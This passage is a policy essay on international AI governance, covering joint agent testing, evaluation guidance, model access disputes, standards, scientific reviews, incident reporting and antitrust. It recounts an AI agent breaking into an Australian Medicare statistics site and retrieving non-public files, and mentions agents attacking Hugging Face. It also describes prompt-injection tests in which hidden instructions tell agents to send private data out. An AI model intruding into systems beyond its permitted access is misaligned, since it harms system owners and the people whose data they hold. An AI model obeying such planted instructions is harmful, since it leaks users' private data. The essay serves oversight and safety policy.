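The network published the results of a third exercise when it met in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The exercise covered agents that use software tools, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full.

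Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. On average, one agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. Automatic judges did worse at grading these tasks than they had at grading simple conversations. The better of two judges disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language.

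A low rate of harmful actions did not always mean that an agent was safe. Canada's reviewers found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. But the agents also failed to use tools correctly much more often in Farsi, so the reviewers concluded that they were less able to carry out the instructions, not more careful. The reviewers expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. The scores alone would have suggested that the agents were safer in Farsi, so an institute that reads another's results needs to know why the agents passed.

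The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests. They gave two open-weight agents tasks from two benchmarks, 40 from Cybench and 79 from Intercode. The testers began with the same settings and then changed one at a time. Most changes made little difference. For example, doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. One agent did worse when the testers increased the randomness of its answers, though the report is inconsistent about which one.

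The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard instructions, one agent solved about 10% of the Cybench tasks and about two-thirds of the Intercode tasks. Two institutes could therefore both test the same agent properly, and one could find it weak at hacking while the other found it fairly capable.

The testers also found faults in the shared tasks. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused one agent to fail four of its ten attempts. In another task, both agents failed all ten times, and the practice computer could not reach a file that the testers could open in a browser. A search found signs of technical trouble in 13% of one agent's failures and 40% of the other's.

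Those tasks were still solvable by other means, so better agents might have coped. But, as with the unsolvable tasks in ExploitGym, anyone who relied on the scores alone would have underestimated the agents, and running the test in ten countries would have produced ten matching scores. (The testers also used a version of Cybench that the American institute had written, although the US was not among the exercise's nine participants.)

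### What the members agree on

In July 2026 the network turned this experience into guidance for third-party evaluators, a group that would include the private verifiers in the new American laws. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests in which software, often another AI model, does the marking. Its main recommendations are:

- Decide on the purpose of the test and define exactly what it should measure before choosing a benchmark.
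- Read some of the benchmark's questions. Check that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether the model may have seen them in training.
- Mark every model's answers by the same criteria.
- Keep the instructions the same when comparing how models respond to them, but adapt them to each model when the aim is to find out the most it can do.
- Record each change to the test and its effect.
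- Compare the automatic marks with human judgements on a representative sample.

The advice on instructions addresses the SQuAD2.0 problem. The American and British methods suit different purposes, so the advice does not make one right and the other wrong. It does require both institutes to say which purpose they had, so that nobody treats their scores as measurements of the same thing.

The guidance does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. It excludes tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It also excludes agents, although many of its recommendations would apply to them. The incidents of summer 2026 involved agents, so the network has not yet agreed on some of the tests that matter most. The AI Security Institute says the network's members plan to work on agents next.

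UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out other disagreements among the members in February 2026. They had not settled what evaluators should do first when money is short, or how much detail to publish. A full description of a test lets others repeat it, but it may also show a criminal how to get dangerous help from a model. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for things like data on chemical weapons and successful jailbreaks. France's institute advises evaluators to ask which decision the result could change before they begin testing, and to start with a cheap test.

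These are sensible answers, but each comes from one member, and no member has to follow another's advice.

### What happens when a government withholds access

The exercises mostly used open-weight models, which the institutes could run without anyone's permission. But testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation, and in autumn 2026 the British institute found that it could easily lose that cooperation.

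In late September, the White House asked leading American developers to stop giving the British institute their new models before release. Officials said the companies were American and the US should check their models first, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which relays British and American press reports. The companies reportedly did not object. Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

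Accounts differ on how firm the instruction was. Reuters called it a request in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, published by The Business Times. Bloomberg reported that the administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure. Either way, the instruction interrupted the work of the network's coordinator, which is also the best-funded government body that regularly tests powerful models.

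The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain would again be able to test the models before release. When Bloomberg asked him how long this would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

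His caution seems justified, because the reversal restored a voluntary arrangement and gave Britain no new right. The American institute's early access began in 2024 with agreements that were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand access to a general-purpose model on the EU market. But this power is less useful before release, when a test can still prevent harm.

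A British law could make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would help if a company were reluctant to cooperate, but much less if the American government were determined to prevent it from cooperating. If that government forbade a developer to cooperate, the developer might have to leave the British market.

Evaluators who are allowed to test a model often get limited access, little information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. If one institute gets two days with a model and another gets three weeks, their results won't be comparable, even if they otherwise follow the same guidance. A clear definition of "appropriate" access would help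 more than another joint exercise with an old model.

### How a technical standard becomes part of the law

A network of institutes can change its guidance after one meeting. A formal standard takes much longer to change, but laws and contracts can refer to it.

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. A country's standards body proposes a new standard, and the committee's members vote on whether to start work. Experts, many of them employees of technology companies, write a draft and revise it in response to comments. National bodies then have twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO says the process usually takes about three years.

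The committee's best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and keeping records. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does these things. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a company could be certified and still release a model that helps people attack computer networks.

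The EU gives some standards a special legal role. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the general requirements of a law into technical detail. They write a standard, sometimes by adopting an ISO text, and national bodies vote on it. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers. A company can use another method, but must prove that it is good enough.

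For the AI Act, this process has been slow. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. Companies complained that they would have to obey rules without knowing what counted as compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026 and would instead start by December 2027. The people these duties would protect have therefore had to wait, partly because committees had not finished the standards.

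In the meantime, developers of general-purpose models have a code of practice to follow. It requires tests that others can reproduce and whose results hold outside the laboratory. The network's guidance could help a developer or regulator decide what that means in practice.

In the United States, NIST can work faster because it does not need a vote by national bodies. It asked for ideas for an AI risk management framework in July 2021 and published the framework about 18 months later, in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and Congress never voted on it, but state law can give companies a reason to use it. A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets a company escape liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially follows NIST's guidance or another recognised framework.

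### When the standard is wrong

A common standard can also spread one mistake to everyone who follows it, which is a form of common-cause failure. The best-known case comes from encryption. In 2006, NIST published a standard with four methods of generating the random numbers that software uses to create secret keys. The National Security Agency, an American spy agency, had promoted one of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG. ISO had also adopted it, and the security company RSA made it the default in a widely used toolkit.

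In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain numbers in the method might be able to predict its output and so break the encryption. NIST did not advise people to stop using the method until September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and removed it from its recommendations the next year. Organisations that trusted the standard therefore shared a possible weakness for years, even if they bought their software from different firms.

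The case also shows two ways to limit the damage. The standard was public, so outsiders could find the flaw, although NIST took far too long to act on it. The standard also offered several methods, so the flaw did not affect users who had chosen a different one. A standard for AI tests could likewise specify how evaluators report their results while allowing more than one benchmark and more than one automatic judge. Results would be less comparable, because different benchmarks give different scores. But institutes could all run one shared test and add their own, so that a misnamed file or a lenient judge would not distort all their results.

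### Three reviews of the evidence

Tests and standards apply to particular models or companies. Governments also want to know what the research as a whole shows, and since 2023 they have supported at least three international efforts to summarize that research.

The most detailed shared scientific assessment is the International AI Safety Report, whose interim version the British institute published in 2024 under a slightly different name. The British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and he leads a team of independent writers. About 30 countries, together with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide on the contents. The first full report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Both cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how developers and governments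 might reduce them, but neither recommends particular laws.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers a wider subject, and its members are chosen through a more political process. It reviews research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. They serve three-year terms as individuals, and no more than two may have the same nationality. The panel published its first assessment in July 2026, in time for the UN dialogue in Geneva.

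The Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025, is a list of research priorities that conference organisers drew up from discussions in Singapore that April. More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments attended. The organisers grouped the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Funders can use the list to look for neglected topics, but it doesn't estimate how likely or serious each danger is.

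| Review | Who chooses the authors | Subject | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | A chair appointed by the UK, with a government-nominated advisory panel | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to reduce the risks | Evidence for governments |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's proposal | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Evidence for UN members and the Geneva dialogue |
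| Singapore Consensus | The conference organisers | Technical safety research | Priorities for researchers and funders |

The safety report and the UN panel overlap most, since both judge the same studies of what advanced models can do. They also share people, including Bengio, who chairs the report, belongs to the panel and helped plan the Singapore conference, which built on his report. If all three describe a danger as serious, a minister is not getting three independent opinions. Some overlap is hard to avoid when few people know the subject well, but it makes the choice of outside reviewers more important.

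Merging the safety report and the UN panel would save some of those experts' time and give governments one document to read. It would also give poorer countries more influence over the review of safety, which a British-led project cannot easily offer. But a merged review would probably be slower. Almost every country accepts the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the main authority on climate science, partly because governments approve its summaries line by line, but its sixth round of reports took more than seven years. Even a two-year review of AI would describe models that developers had already replaced.

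The two reviews also have different political weaknesses. The United States may find the UN panel's work easier to dismiss because it opposes the panel, while the safety report depends on British support, which a future government could withdraw. A merged body would need to publish frequent updates but would be slow to appoint its members, as the panel is. The two would probably do better to stay separate and divide the work. The UN panel could start from the safety report's chapters on dangerous abilities, ask a few members who did not work on that report to check them, and spend most of its time on subjects the report treats only briefly, such as how AI affects schools and jobs in poorer countries.

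## Passing warnings and incident reports between organisations

Joint tests and scientific reviews take months, but an organisation that finds a fault in a system already in use may need to warn others within days, including some it has never dealt with.

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

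### Where a warning can stop

Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that one of its agents has broken into a hospital's server. Her warning could stop at any of six points:

- The engineer may say nothing, because reporting isn't part of her job or because she fears losing it.
- Her managers may treat the break-in as an odd test result, since the industry has no agreed definition of an incident.
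- The company's lawyers may hold the message back because the hospital could sue.
- The security team may keep it secret so that criminals don't learn about the hole.
- The message may reach somebody at the hospital who cannot act on it.
- The hospital may repair its own server without telling others that run the same software.

If the warning has a 90% chance of getting past each point, it has only a 53% chance of getting past all six. With a second, independent route, such as an outside evaluator who also noticed the break-in, the chance that at least one warning gets through rises to 78%.

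Aviation dealt with the fear of punishment by sending reports to an organisation that cannot punish anyone. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential accounts of their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and passes the lessons on to the industry. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident.

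### How computer security built its network

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. The "Morris worm" spread faster than he intended and made thousands of machines too slow to use. A friend posted anonymous instructions for stopping it, but few people received them in time because the worm had disrupted the network. Some administrators had also disconnected their machines for safety, which cut them off from advice.

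Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency had Carnegie Mellon University set up the CERT Coordination Center, which gave people one place to report attacks and get help. Komaitis points out that it did not become a global authority. Governments, companies and universities created their own response teams, closer to the machines they had to protect. These teams had trouble coordinating with each other, which became clear in October 1989 when another worm spread through a NASA network. In 1990 the teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST).

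FIRST now has more than 700 member teams in over 100 countries. Existing members vouch for new ones, so a team in Brazil that finds passwords stolen from a Korean bank can look up a Korean team and expect a competent person to answer. FIRST also maintains a common scale for how serious a software flaw is, and a set of colour labels that tell recipients how widely they may share a message. The labels range from red, for only the people in the conversation, to clear, for anyone.

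All of this depends on goodwill, because FIRST cannot make a member report an attack, repair a fault or answer a message. Its strongest sanction is to suspend or expel the member. The network can also lose members for political reasons. In 2019, FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export restrictions.

AI could use the same kind of directory, but it would solve only part of the problem. A hospital's response team can usually fix the vulnerability an agent used, but the developer may be running thousands of copies of that agent looking for similar ones elsewhere.

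### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading American developers already exchange some warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that dates from July 2023. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about frontier AI risks. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the companies taking part as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers:

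- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, such as who is trying to steal or tamper with a model, and how;
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or to carry out cyberattacks.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. For example, a company could add a rival's newly discovered jailbreak to its own tests or train its model to resist it.

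According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols in the first year. They also used their information-sharing agreement to write guidance on biological and cyber requests that could serve good or bad ends. The Forum does not say how many warnings members shared or how quickly. The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter complains in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether a member faces consequences for withholding information.

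The agreement also currently covers only six companies, and Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents attacked, is not one of them. It helps those six improve their models but gives the victim of an attack no right to be told about it. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring how to share with governments.

The Forum separates this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. It warns that companies will share less if joining a discussion can trigger a duty to report. It therefore favours voluntary channels for near misses, narrow definitions of a reportable incident, and deadlines that leave time for analysis.

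The concern about sharing is reasonable, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow definitions and long deadlines. An easy compromise on deadlines is to let developers send a short notice within a few days and a full explanation later.

### Duties to tell a government

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with fuller reports to follow. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

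California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk. If someone is hurt as a result, it also covers theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law protects some employees who report safety concerns, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

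Both definitions mostly cover harm that has already happened or very large risks. California's definition would probably not cover an agent that breaks into a government website and copies some unimportant files. Yet such a break-in may be the best warning anyone gets before a serious one, as United's near miss was.

California's choice of recipient also raises doubts. The Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for fires, earthquakes and floods, and the law allows but does not require it to pass reports to other authorities, including the federal government. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will see only a yearly summary without company names, starting in 2027.

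Anyone can read the AI Incident Database, which began as a Partnership on AI project, or submit a case to it. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects news stories about AI harm. Researchers can use these public databases to look for patterns across companies, but most entries come from press reports, so an incident that a developer keeps secret will not appear.

| Arrangement | Who reports | To whom | Time limit | Who sees the report |
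|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | Member teams, voluntarily | Any team they choose | None | Whoever the sender's label allows |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies, voluntarily | Other members | None published | Members |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code | Authorities |
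| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger, to an appropriate authority | Officials; yearly anonymous summary for the public |
| S. 5601 (US bill, not law) | Large AI suppliers to the Pentagon | Defense Department | 72 hours for acute national security risks | The department and two congressional committees |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | The database's editors | None | Everyone |

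Congress is considering several other proposals. The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to report safety incidents, according to Saxena. The June draft it grew out of included penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A July bill from Senator Mark Warner would create only a voluntary system, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). S. 5601 would instead use the Pentagon's buying power. It would apply to suppliers with contracts worth at least $100 million that have spent $1 billion on AI research in three years, or that use a model from such a company, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*.

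If several of these became law, a developer might have to report the same incident to half a dozen offices while it was still trying to stop the damage. Cybersecurity already has this problem. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. Governments could keep their separate agencies and still agree on one form and one place to send it.

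### Why rivals keep quiet

Developers would all be safer if they shared every warning, but each has a reason to let the others do it. Suppose each of the Forum's six companies finds one dangerous jailbreak a year. A warning saves each of the other five $1 million and costs the sender $2 million in legal checks, embarrassment and lost advantage over its rivals. If all six share, each company gains $5 million from the others' warnings and loses $2 million by sending its own, a net gain of $3 million. A company that stays silent while the other five share keeps all $5 million.

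It helps that the companies deal with each other year after year, because the others could exclude a company that withheld a warning. That company would save $2 million once and then lose $3 million every year. But the others would have to know that it had found something, and a company that sends no warnings may be hiding its discoveries or may have made none.

Real companies also differ in how much information they have to share. The developer with the best security team will find the most flaws and give away more than it receives, especially if customers choose it for its safety. Confidentiality and legal protection can reduce what the sender loses, so the Forum's rules on permitted uses are probably worth having. A legal duty to report can do more because it binds the company that would otherwise free-ride, although regulators have just as much trouble detecting when a company fails to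 report.

### What competition law permits

Companies sometimes cite competition law (called antitrust law in the US) as another reason for caution. The Sherman Act does not forbid rivals to talk about safety, though it does forbid agreements between them that unreasonably restrain trade, such as a deal to produce less.

In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. They meant technical details, such as the signature of an attack or a way to block it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that such sharing differs from exchanging prices, costs or strategic plans. Reports of jailbreaks and incidents resemble the technical details, while discussions of release dates, training budgets or the pace of development are closer to the exchanges that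 antitrust law forbids.

An AI company can therefore tell its rivals that a certain prompt makes models give help with a dangerous virus. It takes a much greater legal risk if it agrees with them not to release new models until all of them have fixed the problem. A warning such as "Our next model can find flaws in banking software" falls between the two, because it is useful but also gives competitors information about an unreleased product. Warnings about what the Forum calls "capabilities of concern" therefore need more legal care than warnings about jailbreaks.

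A European case shows that technical cooperation can become unlawful. Carmakers worked together on cleaning exhaust gases, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. AI developers who used their meetings to agree to do as little safety work as they could get away with would be in a similar position.

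The argument became public after Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, which called on the industry to slow down and asked for a limited antitrust exemption. Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. The same day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

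On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* also reports that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance to cover AI. By early October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

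Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption that would cover information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. It reportedly went into the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating in late November.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One of them, quoted anonymously in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), cited a Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The Court rejected that defence in 1978, so an agreement that suppresses competition may be illegal even if its motive is safety.

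The exemption dispute is therefore mostly about slowing development, so developers don't need to wait for its outcome to share warnings. Some uncertainty remains because agency guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state prosecutors. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over an alleged agreement among AI developers to slow down. Updating the 2014 statement with examples of safe and unsafe exchanges would give cautious lawyers less reason to block useful messages.

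### The Medicare breach

A warning can take a long time even when it contains no trade secrets, as happened in Australia in 2026. Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, had a public website with statistics on health spending. Most of what follows comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day.

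Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent without the safeguards that public models have was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics site and retrieved public and non-public files.

By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of billions of agent runs. It waited until 10 September to tell Australia, when it sent an email at 2.42 am to an address where the public can report security flaws. The email said that one of OpenAI's models had used a "security vulnerability", and offered a briefing. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until a daily check of the inbox at 2.12 pm the next day.

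After a weekend, staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, at 5.26 p.m. and took the site offline at 6 p.m. They rated the impact as low because they had no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

The rating made sense for an ordinary data leak, but the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, later called the incident the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Because the scale was based on stolen data, officials had no reason to treat that kind of access as urgent. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute both heard about the incident on 19 September, the institute after somebody in a minister's office asked whether anyone had told it.

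By then, officials were also worried about publicity. On 18 September the agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The vulnerable site had already been offline for three days, so secrecy was harder to justify than when the flaw could still be exploited.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in New York on 23 September. He had told Sam Altman that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform his government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* reports that officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until a technical briefing the day before the announcement. A parliamentary hearing followed in October, and the government released the emails on 23 November.

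### What would have shortened the delay

The site stayed online for 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least 29 more to report it. Services Australia then took five days to take the site offline.

A reporting deadline could have shortened only the middle part. If the clock had started on 12 August, the deadlines in existing rules and proposals would have produced these results:

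| Deadline | Latest date for notice | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours, as in S. 5601 | 15 August | 26 |
| 5 days, for a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code | 17 August | 24 |
| 6 business days, OpenAI's later term for incidents ready to disclose | 20 August | 21 |
| 15 days, as in SB 53 | 27 August | 14 |
| 12 business days, OpenAI's later term for incidents that need minor investigation | 28 August | 13 |

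None of these rules would clearly have led anyone to warn the Australian government. S. 5601 concerns the Pentagon, and California's reports go to Californian officials. OpenAI announced its own terms in September, and it decides when an incident is ready to disclose. Australia would need a rule that requires developers to notify the owner of any system their agents enter without permission, even if nobody was hurt. The government could include one in the law for frontier developers that it plans to introduce in 2027.

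The Frontier Model Forum's agreement would not have helped either, because Services Australia isn't a member. A message to the Signals Directorate, which takes computer-security reports at any hour, could have saved most of the five days that Services Australia needed to find the email, check it and close the site. A national office that received every AI incident report could copy each one to the cyber agency, the AI institute and the victim at once. The office would not need any power over them, so a country could have one place to send warnings and still leave the response to several bodies.

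With a 72-hour deadline and a contact who could act within a day, the site might have gone offline on 16 August instead of 15 September. That would still have been 58 days after the break-in. The rest of the delay came before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, so a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened it, and may even give companies a reason not to look for incidents. Developers would also have to monitor agents that can reach the internet and review the records promptly, and an outside evaluator should be able to check that they do. Website owners have some responsibility too, and the Australian inquiry is to examine why the government's own security agencies did not notice the intruder first.

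## Deciding who leads and who fills the gaps

A warning is useful only to someone with the authority to act on it. If OpenAI had told Services Australia about the Medicare break-in on the day it happened, staff could have closed the website that evening, but they could not have stopped the agent, which was running on OpenAI's computers. No Australian authority had a clear power to make an American company switch it off.

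### What information leaves unsettled

Two institutes can share every document they have and still give developers contradictory instructions. The governments and companies that signed the Paris declaration in November 2026, also known as the Paris call, promised to publish model evaluation results unless they are sensitive. One country's institute might think a jailbreak is safe to describe once the developer has repaired the model, while another might think the description would help criminals attack similar models. Even if the two institutes understood each other's reasoning, the developer still wouldn't know which one to obey.

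A problem can also be well known without being anybody's job. Game theorists call one version of this the volunteer's dilemma. Solving the problem is worth b to each of N organisations, but whichever does the work pays a cost c. An organisation that acts gets b − c, while one that waits gets the full b unless all the others wait too. If each waits with probability q, acting and waiting are equally attractive when

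c = bq^(N−1)

The chance that all N wait is then q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If the cost is a quarter of the benefit, nobody acts 6% of the time with two organisations, 18% with five and 21% with ten. So the problem is more likely to go unsolved when more organisations could solve it. Real agencies can talk to each other, and a keen one may volunteer. But in the model, another report about the problem would not change the outcome, because every organisation already knows about it, while a rule making one of them responsible would.

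In an emergency there may be no time to settle either kind of question. The fastest intervention of 2026 came from one government acting alone. In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its newest models, and on 12 June the company took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply, according to Associated Press' *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Anthropic thought the security concern did not justify the order. French President Emmanuel Macron was glad that American officials took the danger seriously but called their response "strictly nationalist". The episode shows that a government with power over a developer can act within days, and that its allies may have no say in how it acts.

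### Two treaties and one family of gases

The conflict over hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) is the best-documented case of two international regimes clashing with nobody able to settle the matter. HFCs are greenhouse gases that industry adopted under the Montreal Protocol to replace gases that damage ozone. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, a common coolant in cars, warms the climate more than 1,000 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The Montreal Protocol's fund helped factories in developing countries pay for the switch. Then in 1997, governments included HFCs among the gases that rich countries had to limit under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Many governments were now paying to spread HFCs under the Montreal Protocol while promising to limit them under the Kyoto Protocol.

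The climate treaty undermined the ozone treaty in return. Under Kyoto, companies could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making an older coolant called HCFC-22. HFC-23 traps so much heat that the credits could be worth more than the coolant. Factories therefore had a reason to make extra HCFC-22, an ozone-damaging chemical that the Montreal Protocol was meant to eliminate. The EU stopped accepting these credits in its carbon market in 2013.

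Everyone involved had the information they needed, since experts who advised the two regimes had published a joint report on the overlap in 2005. But as Cihon and colleagues point out, the bodies that run environmental treaties do not have to defer to the UN Environment Programme when their work overlaps, so no one could rule on which treaty applied. In 2009 two island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, proposed phasing down HFCs under the ozone treaty. India, China and others replied that HFCs do not harm ozone and so belonged in the climate talks, where they expected rich countries to act first. The dispute was about who would pay as well as which treaty applied. It ended in October 2016 in Kigali, Rwanda, when governments agreed to phase down HFCs under the ozone treaty and promised developing countries later deadlines and help with the cost.

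Supporters of decentralised governance can fairly say that the two regimes resolved their conflict without a world environment organisation. The ozone treaty already had the experts, the fund and the habit of cooperation that the new task needed. A central body might not have been quicker, since India and China would still have had to accept its decision. But the talks took seven years from the first proposal, which would be far too slow for a dispute about AI.

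### Leadership without command

The political economist Elinor Ostrom doubted that every shared problem needs one authority. In the 1970s, she and her colleagues compared American police forces and found that small and medium-sized departments usually patrolled and answered calls at least as well as large ones did. Crime laboratories and radio dispatch worked better on a larger scale. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), she argued that cities, companies and countries should start cutting emissions without waiting for a global treaty. They could learn from each other's experiments, and many cuts would bring local benefits, such as cleaner air.

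Her police research suggests a sensible division of labour for AI. Watching how hospitals and employers use a model is like patrolling, and bodies close to the users can do it. Testing whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons is more like running a crime laboratory, because it needs rare specialists and expensive equipment.

The comparison with climate change is less helpful. A city that cleans up its air benefits even if no other city follows, but a country that makes its developers hold back a dangerous model gains little if a company elsewhere releases a similar one the next month. Independent experiments are a good way to discover better tests, but they don't restrain the least careful developer. Ostrom herself listed free riding and inconsistent rules among the weaknesses of polycentric systems. Cihon and colleagues add that a few powerful states can dominate a "free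 market" of institutions, especially in AI, where computing power and expertise are so concentrated.

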